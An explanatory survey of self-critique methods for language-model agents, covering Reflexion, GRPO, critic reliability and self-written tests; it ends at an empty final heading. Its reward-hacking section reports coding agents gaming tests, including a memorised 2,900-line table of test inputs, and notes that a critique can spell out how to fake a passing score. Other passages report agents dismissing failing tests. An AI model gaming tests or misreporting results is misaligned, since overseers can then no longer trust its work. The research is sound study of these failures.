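# Language-model self-critique as a training signal for agents

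## The agent loop and where a critique enters it

A language-model agent is a program that puts a large language model in a loop with an environment. The model reads an observation and writes an action, such as a shell command, a web search or an edit to a file. The program carries out the action and returns the next observation, and the loop runs until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. Agents fail often, and much of the research on improving them is about how to use records of these failures.

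In self-critique, the model that acted (or a copy of it) reads the record of an attempt and judges what went wrong, and that judgement changes how the agent acts next time. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) made the idea well known. Its agents keep written lessons instead of updating their weights. Other systems use the model's written critiques or scores to update the weights.

### One failed test, three repairs

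Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that reads invoice dates from a supplier's file and returns them in year-month-day form. The agent prints the first row, finds 03/04/2026, and reads it as 4 March. It writes a month-first parser, tries it on that one row, gets no error and submits. The test fails because the supplier is British and writes the day first, so the expected date is 3 April.

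The *policy* is whatever determines the agent's next action. It includes the model's weights, prompt, memory and tools, since changing any of them can change what the agent does. The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: the instructions, the printed row, the parser, the trial run, the submission and the failed test. The *reward* is a number that scores the trajectory, here 0 for a failed test and 1 for a pass.

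With θ for the policy, τ for the trajectory and r for the reward, any method of learning from experience has the form

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ′ is the policy after the update. The notation comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, who let θ cover the model, memory, tools and workflow at once. They also let r stand for verbal feedback, as do Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. It is clearer to keep r as a number and give the words their own letter:

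c = C(τ, r)

θ′ = U(θ, c)

The critic C reads the trajectory and the reward and writes a critique c. U is whatever applies the critique to the policy. In this pure form, the experience reaches the policy only through the text of c, so if the critic misses the date format, U has no other source for it.

The older way to fix such a failure doesn't use a critic. An engineer reads the log and adds a rule to the program: if the first number in any row exceeds 12, parse the whole file day-first. The rule is exact and holds on every run, but someone has to understand each new failure before writing a rule for it. Rules also cover only the conditions someone thought to code, and this one doesn't help with a file in which every invoice falls in the first twelve days of a month.

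A gradient step needs access to the weights, a reward, and many attempts of varying quality. The training algorithm makes the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. This can instil habits that nobody could write down as a rule, such as a general tendency to look at more data before choosing a format. But a reward of 0 doesn't identify what went wrong, such as a mistake with dates. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main bottleneck for long tasks, because a score for the whole trajectory makes it hard to tell which tool call in a long chain was at fault. *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents made of several modules, where a wrong answer may come from a bad search query, a lost memory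 entry or the final write-up.

A written critique of the failed run might read: "The file also contains 17/04/2026, so its dates are day-first. Read the whole column before choosing a format." A model can write such a critique after a single failure. The critique can express anything that fits in a few sentences, including a condition, a reason and an alternative. It helps only if the model can find the cause in the log and the agent acts on the advice. But the agent may ignore the critique, and a false critique can be as fluent as a true one.

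*Breaking Babel* (2026), which describes a system for translating subtitles, gives a real example of this kind. One agent kept translating interjections literally, so that "Oh, boy." came out in Chinese as "Oh, child." The critique recommended "rules for interjections, short-line context, and register preservation", and the system rewrote that agent's prompt to match, without changing any weights.

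### What a gradient step does with the scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, is a widely used gradient method for language models. It addresses the problem that a raw reward means little by itself, since passing a test that the agent always passes is no reason to change anything. Training therefore uses the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt did than some baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the expected reward. Reinforcement learning researchers also call this network a critic, but it outputs only a number, without an explanation, and is unrelated to the critic C above.

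GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts with one another. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

Suppose the agent tries the date task five times and earns rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The mean is 0.4, so each pass lies 0.6 above it and each failure 0.4 below. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.49. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. (These figures divide by five. Code that divides by four, as statisticians do for a sample, gives +1.10 and −0.73.)

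Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. For each token the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

averaged over tokens and attempts. The clipping removes any gain from pushing a probability further than a fraction ε in the favoured direction on one batch. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

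So in a failed attempt, the sensible command that opened the file gets the same −0.82 as the month-first parser. Over many groups, good commands appear in both passes and failures, so their penalties tend to cancel out. This is one reason the method needs so many attempts; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. The paper also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which narrows down where a mistake occurred but requires another model to score the steps.

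Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as a bias of the method. If only one of the five attempts passes, for example, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.4 and the passing attempt gets an advantage of +2.0. Some implementations leave out the division. If all five attempts misread the date, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The log of any one of those attempts, together with the file, may still be enough to work out the answer, so a critic can probably add the most in cases like this.

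### Verdict and explanation

An *evaluator* gives a verdict or a score, while a *critic* explains in words what went wrong or right. One model often does both in a single reply, so the two roles are easy to confuse. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares three kinds of feedback that help distinguish them. The first says only that the solution is incorrect, which carries no more information than a score of 0. The second adds the right answer. The third is a step-by-step assessment that a model writes and ends with a verdict. Only the third tries to explain the error, and its explanation is the model's own opinion.

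A critic can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones without being good at giving feedback that leads to a better answer, and vice versa. *Critique-RL* (2025) calls the first ability *discriminability* and the second *helpfulness*. It first trains the critic to judge answers correctly, then rewards it according to how the acting model's answer turns out, with a constraint meant to keep its judgments from getting worse.

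A critic also needs information on which to base its judgment. *Outside evidence* is information that the model did not produce by judging itself, such as test results, known answers or outcomes in the environment. With the test output, the date critic can easily spot the swapped month and day, because the expected value is 2026-04-03 and the actual value is 2026-03-04. Without it, the critic has only the task, the code and the same assumptions that produced the bug. A model that read 03/04 as a March date while writing the parser may well do so again while reviewing it and accept the faulty code, which is called a *false acceptance*.

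A critic can also learn from execution results without receiving them as input. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic for generated web pages that receives the requirements and the source code but never the results of running the page in a browser. During training, those results determine whether the critic's diagnosis earns a reward.

A useful critique has to identify correctly whether the attempt failed, where it failed, and why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes failure analysis in nearly the same terms. An evaluator with a good test can determine whether the attempt failed, but finding where and why is harder.

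In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) define where a failed run went wrong as its earliest decisive error. A step is a decisive error if some replacement for it, with everything earlier unchanged, would have led to success. Taken literally, this can pick too early a step, since a brilliant first move might rescue almost any run. Their guideline for human annotators therefore counts a step only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. In the date example, that means committing to month-first, not printing a single row. The definition seems workable. Two annotators agreed well on 102 failed coding runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), and when the team corrected the marked step in 30 of those runs and let the agent continue, all 30 succeeded.

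Software is much worse than the annotators at finding the step responsible for a failure. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) reported that their best configurations reached 46.0% accuracy on failures from automatically generated multi-agent systems and 29.1% on failures from hand-built ones, outperforming the specialised methods they compared against. On this evidence, a critic that attributes a failure to a particular step is wrong more often than not.

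A critique can also identify the right step but give the wrong reason. Suppose the critic correctly blames the parser but attributes the error to a faulty date library. The agent switches libraries, still reads dates month-first, and fails on the next British file.

### Where the words go

U can make either a *context update*, which changes the prompt, the memory or the surrounding program while the weights stay fixed, or a *weight update*, which changes the model's parameters by gradient descent. For example, a sentence about date formats can go into a memory file, or a training procedure can use it to make day-first parsing more probable even when the sentence isn't in the prompt.

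A context update takes effect on the next task, and a person can read it and delete it. But it takes up room in a limited context window, and every later call has to process it. A weight update takes more compute to make and can damage performance on other tasks, but takes little compute to use afterwards. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), agents that adapted through their weights needed 62.6% fewer input tokens on writing tasks and 88.3% fewer on data visualization than agents that adapted through context.

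*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of the two routes. It tests one nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments, scoring the model on each task before it can learn from that task.

| What changed between tasks | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Context, best policy | 49.4% |
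| Both | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from putting past attempts in context, though GRPO alone did slightly better on the database tasks. Agents that could see past attempts also increasingly submitted database code without running a single query to check it, and adding GRPO restored much of the checking. The context held raw replays of earlier attempts with their outcomes, but no written critique. The experiment therefore compares updating the context with updating the weights, and leaves open how much a written explanation would add to either.

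### Two ways the loop goes wrong

*Reward hacking* is raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. The date agent could do it by returning 2026-04-03 whatever the input. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Their main result is that a proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant.

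*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking by coding agents. Agents build a program against visible tests of single features, and hidden tests then combine those features. The hacking gap is the difference in pass rates between the two sets of tests. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Some of the gap presumably comes from honest failure to make the features work together, so it probably overstates hacking.

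A critic does not automatically protect against any of this, because a critique such as "The test expects 2026-04-03, so return that" accurately describes how to raise the score. Hacking can also occur without training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which feedback loops produced hacking in context, with the weights fixed.

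*Drift* is gradual, unintended change in behaviour over repeated updates. It too can happen without any change to the weights, as *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces one form of it to repeated summarising. Each rewrite of a stored note drops some detail, until a user's mild preference has become a strong one. Evaluators can drift as well. A *live* evaluator changes along with the model it scores, so its standard can shift unintentionally. A *frozen* evaluator, which is a fixed copy of the model or another fixed model, keeps the same standard, but *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that if it is biased, it will keep selecting for that bias.

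Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, locate the danger in the step between proposing an update and committing it. The fact that an update helped once does not show that it is safe to apply everywhere. For example, an agent might correctly store the note "This supplier writes the day first". If a few rounds of editing shorten the note to "dates are day-first", it will break the parser on American invoices.

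## Reflexion: written lessons in place of a weight update

Reflexion updates only an agent's context, by adding written notes such as "This supplier writes the day first." Shinn and colleagues presented the method in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with GPT-4 as the strongest model in their experiments. Other researchers had already used models to revise a single answer or debug a program from its error messages. Reflexion added a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next, so an agent can start over with advice drawn from its own failures. Later systems for learning from written critiques often build on this loop or use it as a baseline.

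### Act, score, reflect, retry

Reflexion has three parts. The *actor* is the language model that attempts the task. For tasks with many steps, it follows ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. The *evaluator* may be a comparison with a known answer, a few lines of code or another call to a language model. The *self-reflection model* is the critic, which writes a few sentences of advice in the first person.

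With t counting the attempts, the loop runs like this:

1. The actor attempts the task with the lessons in its memory, which produces the trajectory τ_t.
2. The evaluator computes a score r_t from τ_t. If the attempt passes, the loop ends.
3. The self-reflection model writes a lesson from τ_t, r_t and the lessons already in memory.
4. The program adds the lesson to the memory, drops the oldest one if the memory is full, resets the environment and goes back to step 1.

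In the notation θ′ = U(θ, c), U only appends c to the actor's context. The memory holds three lessons in the household and question-answering experiments and one in the programming experiments, because context windows were short at the time.

Each lesson applies to a single task. The agent retries the same room or question, and the results for those tasks count a success on any allowed attempt. They therefore measure how well the agent recovers from a failure, not whether it gets better at the next problem.

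Shinn and colleagues compare a lesson to a gradient because it gives the agent a direction in which to improve, but they acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success. The comparison is loose, since a lesson is only a model's guess about what to change.

### The mug and the desk lamp

ALFWorld is a text-only household simulator. The agent types a command such as "open drawer 6" and gets back a sentence about what happened. In one example from Shinn and colleagues, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

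On its first trial, the agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, which has a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug, writes that it needs to find a lamp, and walks to desk 2. Desk 2 has an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and some pencils, but no lamp. The agent still writes that it has found one and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens and the trial fails.

In its reflection, the agent blames the order of its search: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It also notes that the lamp is on desk 1 and plans to go there. On the second trial, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp, completing the task in three actions.

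The reflection seems wrong to blame the failure on taking the mug first, since the agent does the same on the second trial and succeeds. The first trial failed because the agent walked away from a lamp and then tried to use one that wasn't there. The second succeeded because the reflection mentioned the lamp's location in passing, which helped only because the reset put everything back in the same place. In a different room, the advice about order would probably have been useless. So a better second attempt is weak evidence that the critic correctly diagnosed the first failure.

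### Household tasks and Wikipedia questions

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed, so Reflexion needs another way to decide when to stop an attempt. Shinn and colleagues wrote a simple heuristic that stops the attempt if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model decide.

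With the heuristic, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. A comparison agent that got the same resets but no lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 percentage points behind. In most of the failures that Reflexion removed, the agent had acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

The heuristic contains no information about mugs or lamps. It works because its task is easy. The environment confirms every success, so the agent can't mistake a failed attempt for a finished one. At worst, the heuristic interrupts an attempt that was going well.

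HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. On a sample of 100 questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68% to 80% when the agent was given the relevant passages, and from 39% to 51% when it had to search for them. The agent retried each question until it answered correctly or failed three times in a row.

Some of this gain could come from seeing the previous attempt. To test this, Shinn and colleagues gave one agent its last trajectory and another agent both the trajectory and a written reflection. The reflection added 8 percentage points. This is the paper's best evidence that an explanation helps more than the raw record alone, though the difference was only eight questions.

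The HotpotQA totals need more caution because the evaluator compares each answer with the true one and tells the agent whether they match. The agent never sees the true answer, but this feedback can be most of the information it needs. One example asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent says Doherty, and the evaluator rejects the answer. On the next try, the agent credits each musician with seven bands, yet concludes that Craig has been in more, and passes. Ruling out rejected answers can't explain the 8-point gain, since the comparison agent also saw its rejected answer. But an agent answering a user's question has no such evaluator, so 80% overstates how often it would be right.

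Reflexion's advantage over plain retries has also been hard to reproduce. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini as the actor, Reflexion scored 49% on HotpotQA and 76.1% on ALFWorld, while retries without memory scored 50% and 74.6%.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the programming experiments, Reflexion has the model write its own tests to check its code. The best known of the benchmarks, HumanEval, uses hidden tests to check short Python functions that the model writes. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems on which a single submission passes, so letting the agent retry against the hidden tests would invalidate it.

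The model first reasons about what the function should do and proposes tests, each with a written description. The program discards any test that isn't valid code and keeps at most six. If the agent's function passes all of them, the agent submits it. If any fail, the agent reflects on the failures and rewrites the function.

Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, a record at the time. On 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, it raised the number solved from three to six. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, the score fell.

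| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Wrong, among solutions that passed the agent's tests | Right, among solutions that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

The rates in the last two columns, which Shinn and colleagues label false positives and false negatives, are conditional on the test verdict. Of the MBPP Python solutions that passed the agent's tests, 16.3% were wrong. The labels are easy to misread because a false positive rate normally means the share of wrong solutions that pass a test.

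They blame the MBPP result on these false acceptances, and the numbers partly bear this out. Suppose the rates describe the final submissions, and let p be the share of MBPP Python submissions that passed the agent's tests. Then

0.837p + 0.59(1 − p) = 0.771

which gives p ≈ 0.73. So on about 12% of all MBPP problems (0.73 × 0.163) the agent submitted wrong code that its own tests had approved. The same calculation for HumanEval gives about 1%. That accounts for 11 of the 14 points between Reflexion's scores on the two benchmarks.

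Tests that accept wrong code don't explain why Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone. If the agent's first attempt is wrong but passes its tests, the agent submits that attempt, as GPT-4 alone would have done. This misses a chance to improve but can't lower the score. On MBPP in Rust, the tests accepted wrong code at the same rate, and Reflexion still scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-4 alone.

The agent can score below the baseline only if it breaks code that was already correct (or has bad luck, since the two scores come from separate runs). The last column suggests how this happens. On MBPP Python, 59% of the solutions that failed the agent's tests were correct, the highest figure in the table. For example, the date agent might write a correct day-first parser and a mistaken test that expects 2026-03-04. The parser fails the test, the reflection advises reading the month first, and the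 rewritten parser passes. The agent then submits the wrong parser, which appears in the table as a wrong acceptance even though a wrong rejection caused the error.

Shinn and colleagues considered false rejections less harmful than false acceptances, because the agent might identify the test as faulty and leave its code alone. This is possible, but the critic would have to reject the evaluator's result using the same understanding that produced the bad test.

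### Taking the parts away

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust, and removed one part of Reflexion at a time. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of the problems. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both.

Without tests, the agent can't tell whether its code is already correct, so it goes through every round of reflection and breaks some correct programs by editing them. Tests therefore give the agent a stopping rule as well as information about errors.

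Without reflection, the agent sees which tests failed and goes straight to rewriting. The tests and the compiler caught mistakes, but the rewrites didn't fix them. Describing the problem in words before editing seems to be what enabled the agent to fix it. In these results, performance improved only when the agent had both tests and reflection; tests alone made no difference, and reflection alone lowered it.

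That reading is plausible, but it rests on very little data. Each eight-point step is four problems out of 50, and a single score near 60% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven points. The drop to 52% is easier to believe than the exact size of any gap, because it has a clear mechanism.

A separate reflection step may also have become less useful as models improved. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested a coding agent that already received execution feedback, with and without an added instruction to reflect. The agent solved 96.4% of its tasks in both cases.

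### How far to trust a self-written test

A test written by the model is only partly outside evidence. The output comes from running the program, but the model supplies the expected value that the output has to match, and that value might be wrong.

The code a model is testing can influence the tests it writes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty Python solutions from five models, left out those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and asked the models to write tests for the rest. They counted a fault as caught only if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the model had seen the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests didn't close the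 gap, and neither the number of tests nor their coverage of the code explained it. Most likely the model took its expected values from the code it had just seen.

Writing the tests first, in a fresh conversation, is therefore an easy improvement, although it still missed three quarters of these deliberately hard faults. Using a different model to write the tests may help less than expected. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs after changes to a software library, found that when a model misreads a release note, it tends to write tests that agree with the misreading. But the study found no sign that a model's tests are especially likely to miss that model's own errors, and the test writer's skill seemed to matter more than its independence.

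More capable models haven't removed the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend software features through several stages without feedback from the hidden tests. When an agent's last test run in a stage passed, the new behaviour passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, against 50.4% for all stages. Mistakes from earlier stages account for much of this. Yet even straight after a correct stage, 28.7% of the passing runs were false acceptances, and the overall failure rate at that point was 29.8%, so a pass gave almost no information. (The agents could also run tests that came with the project, so these figures aren't purely about self-written ones.)

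Agents also disregard failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated to its changes or older than them. It first ran the test on the original code to check in only 23 of those 321 stages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a related lapse in at least 43 of 300 failed submissions, where the agent's own test output had already listed a test that later failed in grading.

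False acceptance may do less harm than these rates suggest, for the same reason as on MBPP. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty patch, but only 2% to 6% later arrived at a correct one. Stopping early therefore seldom prevented the agent from finding a solution.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to write new test files, or to avoid writing them, while working on 500 real software issues. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 for any model, and no change was statistically significant. The test files held more statements that print values than statements that check them, so agents seem to use their tests largely to see what the code is doing. That can be useful, but Reflexion uses tests to decide whether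 the work is finished.

### Where the lessons did nothing

Reflexion did not improve starchat-beta, a weak open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can state useful corrections. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a model that writes bad lessons from one that writes bad tests or can't follow good advice.

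Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They attribute this to the amount of exploration the task requires. In ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are available, and on Wikipedia a vague search query can work. Queries in WebShop have to be precise, and from a failed purchase the agent learns that it bought the wrong product but not which search would have found the right one.

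Bai and colleagues tested newer models on WebShop and found that Reflexion did better than plain retries with two models and worse with a third. Reflexion can do worse because a wrong lesson about why an attempt failed can keep the agent from trying the route that would have worked.

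## BenchTrace: does the critic find the real cause of a failure?

Reflexion's agents on HotpotQA learned after every attempt whether their answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without that signal. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer, and then asked the question again with the review in the prompt, for at most two rounds. In one version, a program compared each answer with the known one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. In the other, which they call *intrinsic self-correction*, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GPT-4 scored as follows:

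| Dataset | First answer | After review, with the answer key | After two reviews, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the score cannot fall, because the loop keeps right answers and retries only wrong ones. Guessing would also raise the score. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing among those not yet rejected would correct half of the wrong answers within two more tries (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). GPT-3.5 started at 75.8% on this dataset and reached 89.7% with its reviews, compared with the 87.9% expected from guessing. GPT-4 with its reviews scored below the 91% expected from guessing.

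Without the answer key, GPT-4 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. It answered only 200 questions per dataset (100 for HotpotQA), so the drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full CommonSenseQA set, and its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, which is hard to attribute to chance. The wording of the review prompt mattered a lot, though. When the prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell by only half a point on each of the two datasets tested.

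Reviewing also uses extra model calls, which might improve results more if used another way. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers for two rounds reached 83.0%, using nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Why good first answers make review risky

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The review changes accuracy by

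(1 − a)f − ab

which is positive only if f/b > a/(1 − a). When half the first answers are right, the review only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. At 95% accuracy, it has to fix them at more than 19 times that rate. So as an agent improves, the same critic can go from useful to harmful without getting any worse.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes experiments from 2024 that fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 wrote four answers to a question, criticised each one, and then gave a final answer based on the answers and critiques. On HotpotQA, this lowered its accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2%. When the model saw its four answers without the critiques, its accuracy was 80.8%, so the critiques caused the drop. Yang then planted wrong answers among ten candidates to vary how many were right. Critiques helped on easy questions only when fewer than about 20%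 of the candidates were right, and on hard questions only when fewer than about 50% were. Critiques did improve results on TruthfulQA, a test built to catch untruthful answers.

People seem to be better than models at reviewing an earlier answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers and five models answer questions, then see an earlier answer and keep or change it. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the workers' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points. When guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, the workers' error fell and every model's error rose.

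The comparison somewhat favors people because, on the film ratings, they started out less accurate than all five models. After revising, they were about as accurate as the worst model had been on its first try. The prompt also attributed the earlier answer to another annotator and asked the model to agree or disagree, which invites changes. A neutral prompt reduced the harm on film ratings but didn't remove it.

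The models could often identify wrong answers to the maths questions, and revised them between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. But a revised wrong answer may still be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.9% right on its first pass. If a third of its revised wrong answers came out right, it would have to revise wrong answers almost 15 times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

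Tao and colleagues measured correction separately from detection by telling each model only whether its answer was right. Picking at random from the three remaining options would fix 33.3% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 fixed about 17%. The two weakest models presumably kept their original answer or switched to another plausible wrong one. Detecting an error was of little use to them because they had no better answer to replace it with.

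Tao and colleagues conclude that revision without external information cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer, which seems too strong. The crowdworkers improved without new information. The answer to a maths question follows from the question, so more thinking can be enough to find it. In one of the paper's own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made a statistically significant gain on questions about the order of events, from 53.0% to 54.8%. The data support the narrower conclusion that these models rarely gained anything from these prompts.

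The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* gives a more workable rule, that self-correction succeeds with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, but some of the methods it includes use external feedback or fine-tuning.

### The same mistake again

A model can also write about why an attempt failed and then fail in the same way. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new item needed a tempting wrong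 answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing item. Three models judged the results. Each writing model then reflected on its rejected items and tried to replace them.

The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. As with the answer key on HotpotQA, the share could not fall, because accepted items stayed accepted. Replacements that failed did so for the same reason as the original 85.4% of the time. Chance alone would give 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The models therefore repeated their mistakes somewhat more often than if they had ignored the first one. In one session, o4-mini picked a famous riddle about lily pads that double every day, wrongly reasoned that it wasn't part of the test, and picked it again after reflecting.

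Replacements written after a reflection that fully explained the failure did best, by roughly one extra valid item. Reflections in the form of keywords or step-by-step instructions did no better than a plain request to try again.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how reasoning models check their own answers without being asked. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often double-check their answers to maths problems, but most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning. R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

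The same researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut the reasoning off after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to identify the cause, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model corrected its answer in 43 cases. This suggests that the models could identify causes but seldom did so unprompted. But some of the 43 would probably have been corrected on any second try. The researchers also intervened only on answers they knew to be wrong, so the test couldn't show whether the prompt would make a model abandon right answers.

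### Three questions about a failed episode

Most of these experiments involve a single short answer, but an agent's critic may have to read a hundred steps and work out which ones mattered. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this ability. It contains 1,821 annotated episodes (recorded trajectories) from six tasks: text-adventure games (Jericho), household chores (ALFWorld), grid navigation, simulated science experiments, online shopping for several products at once, and group trip planning. The episodes come from several models and agent designs. When an agent stopped improving, people helped it past the obstacle so that later episodes would include new kinds of failure.

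Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated every episode separately. Each marked up to three core failures and gave the steps, type and cause of each. A core failure is a mistake that caused the episode to fail or prevented a significant gain in score. A human expert settled their disagreements about core failures.

The benchmark gives a model three tasks. In *detection*, the model judges whether the agent's performance has room for improvement. In *localization*, it identifies up to three ranges of steps where things went wrong. In *diagnosis*, it receives the correct range and gives the type of failure and a one-sentence description.

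| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, accuracy | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Localization, average overlap with the true range | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Diagnosis, right type of failure | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Diagnosis, description (a judge model's score, 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The detection scores mean very little because every episode in the dataset contains a failure, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 100%. The prompt for the text adventures also includes the agent's score next to the maximum. Detection is harder on group travel planning, where agents typically complete most of the task and the errors are subtle. Accuracy there was 60% for Qwen3-32B and 66% for GPT-4.1. Those figures probably better indicate how a critic would do on an attempt that looks fine.

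In the more useful test, the questions come in sequence, so a model has to detect the failure, locate it and then explain it. Each model passed all three stages on fewer than 30% of episodes. To pass localization, a model had to give a range of steps whose overlap with the true range (the steps they share, divided by all the steps in either) was at least 0.6. If the true range is steps 10 to 14, an answer of 11 to 15 passes with 0.67 but 12 to 16 fails with 0.43, so some of the failures are near misses.

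The right diagnosis can also be debatable. The two annotators' agreement on the type of failure, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.23 on grid navigation to 0.64 on shopping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped write the reference diagnoses and also judged the models' descriptions against them. A critic with a different but defensible explanation could easily lose marks, so the true success rate may be higher than the benchmark shows. But it would have to be much higher before an agent could safely act on every diagnosis.

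### Does a correct diagnosis change what the agent does?

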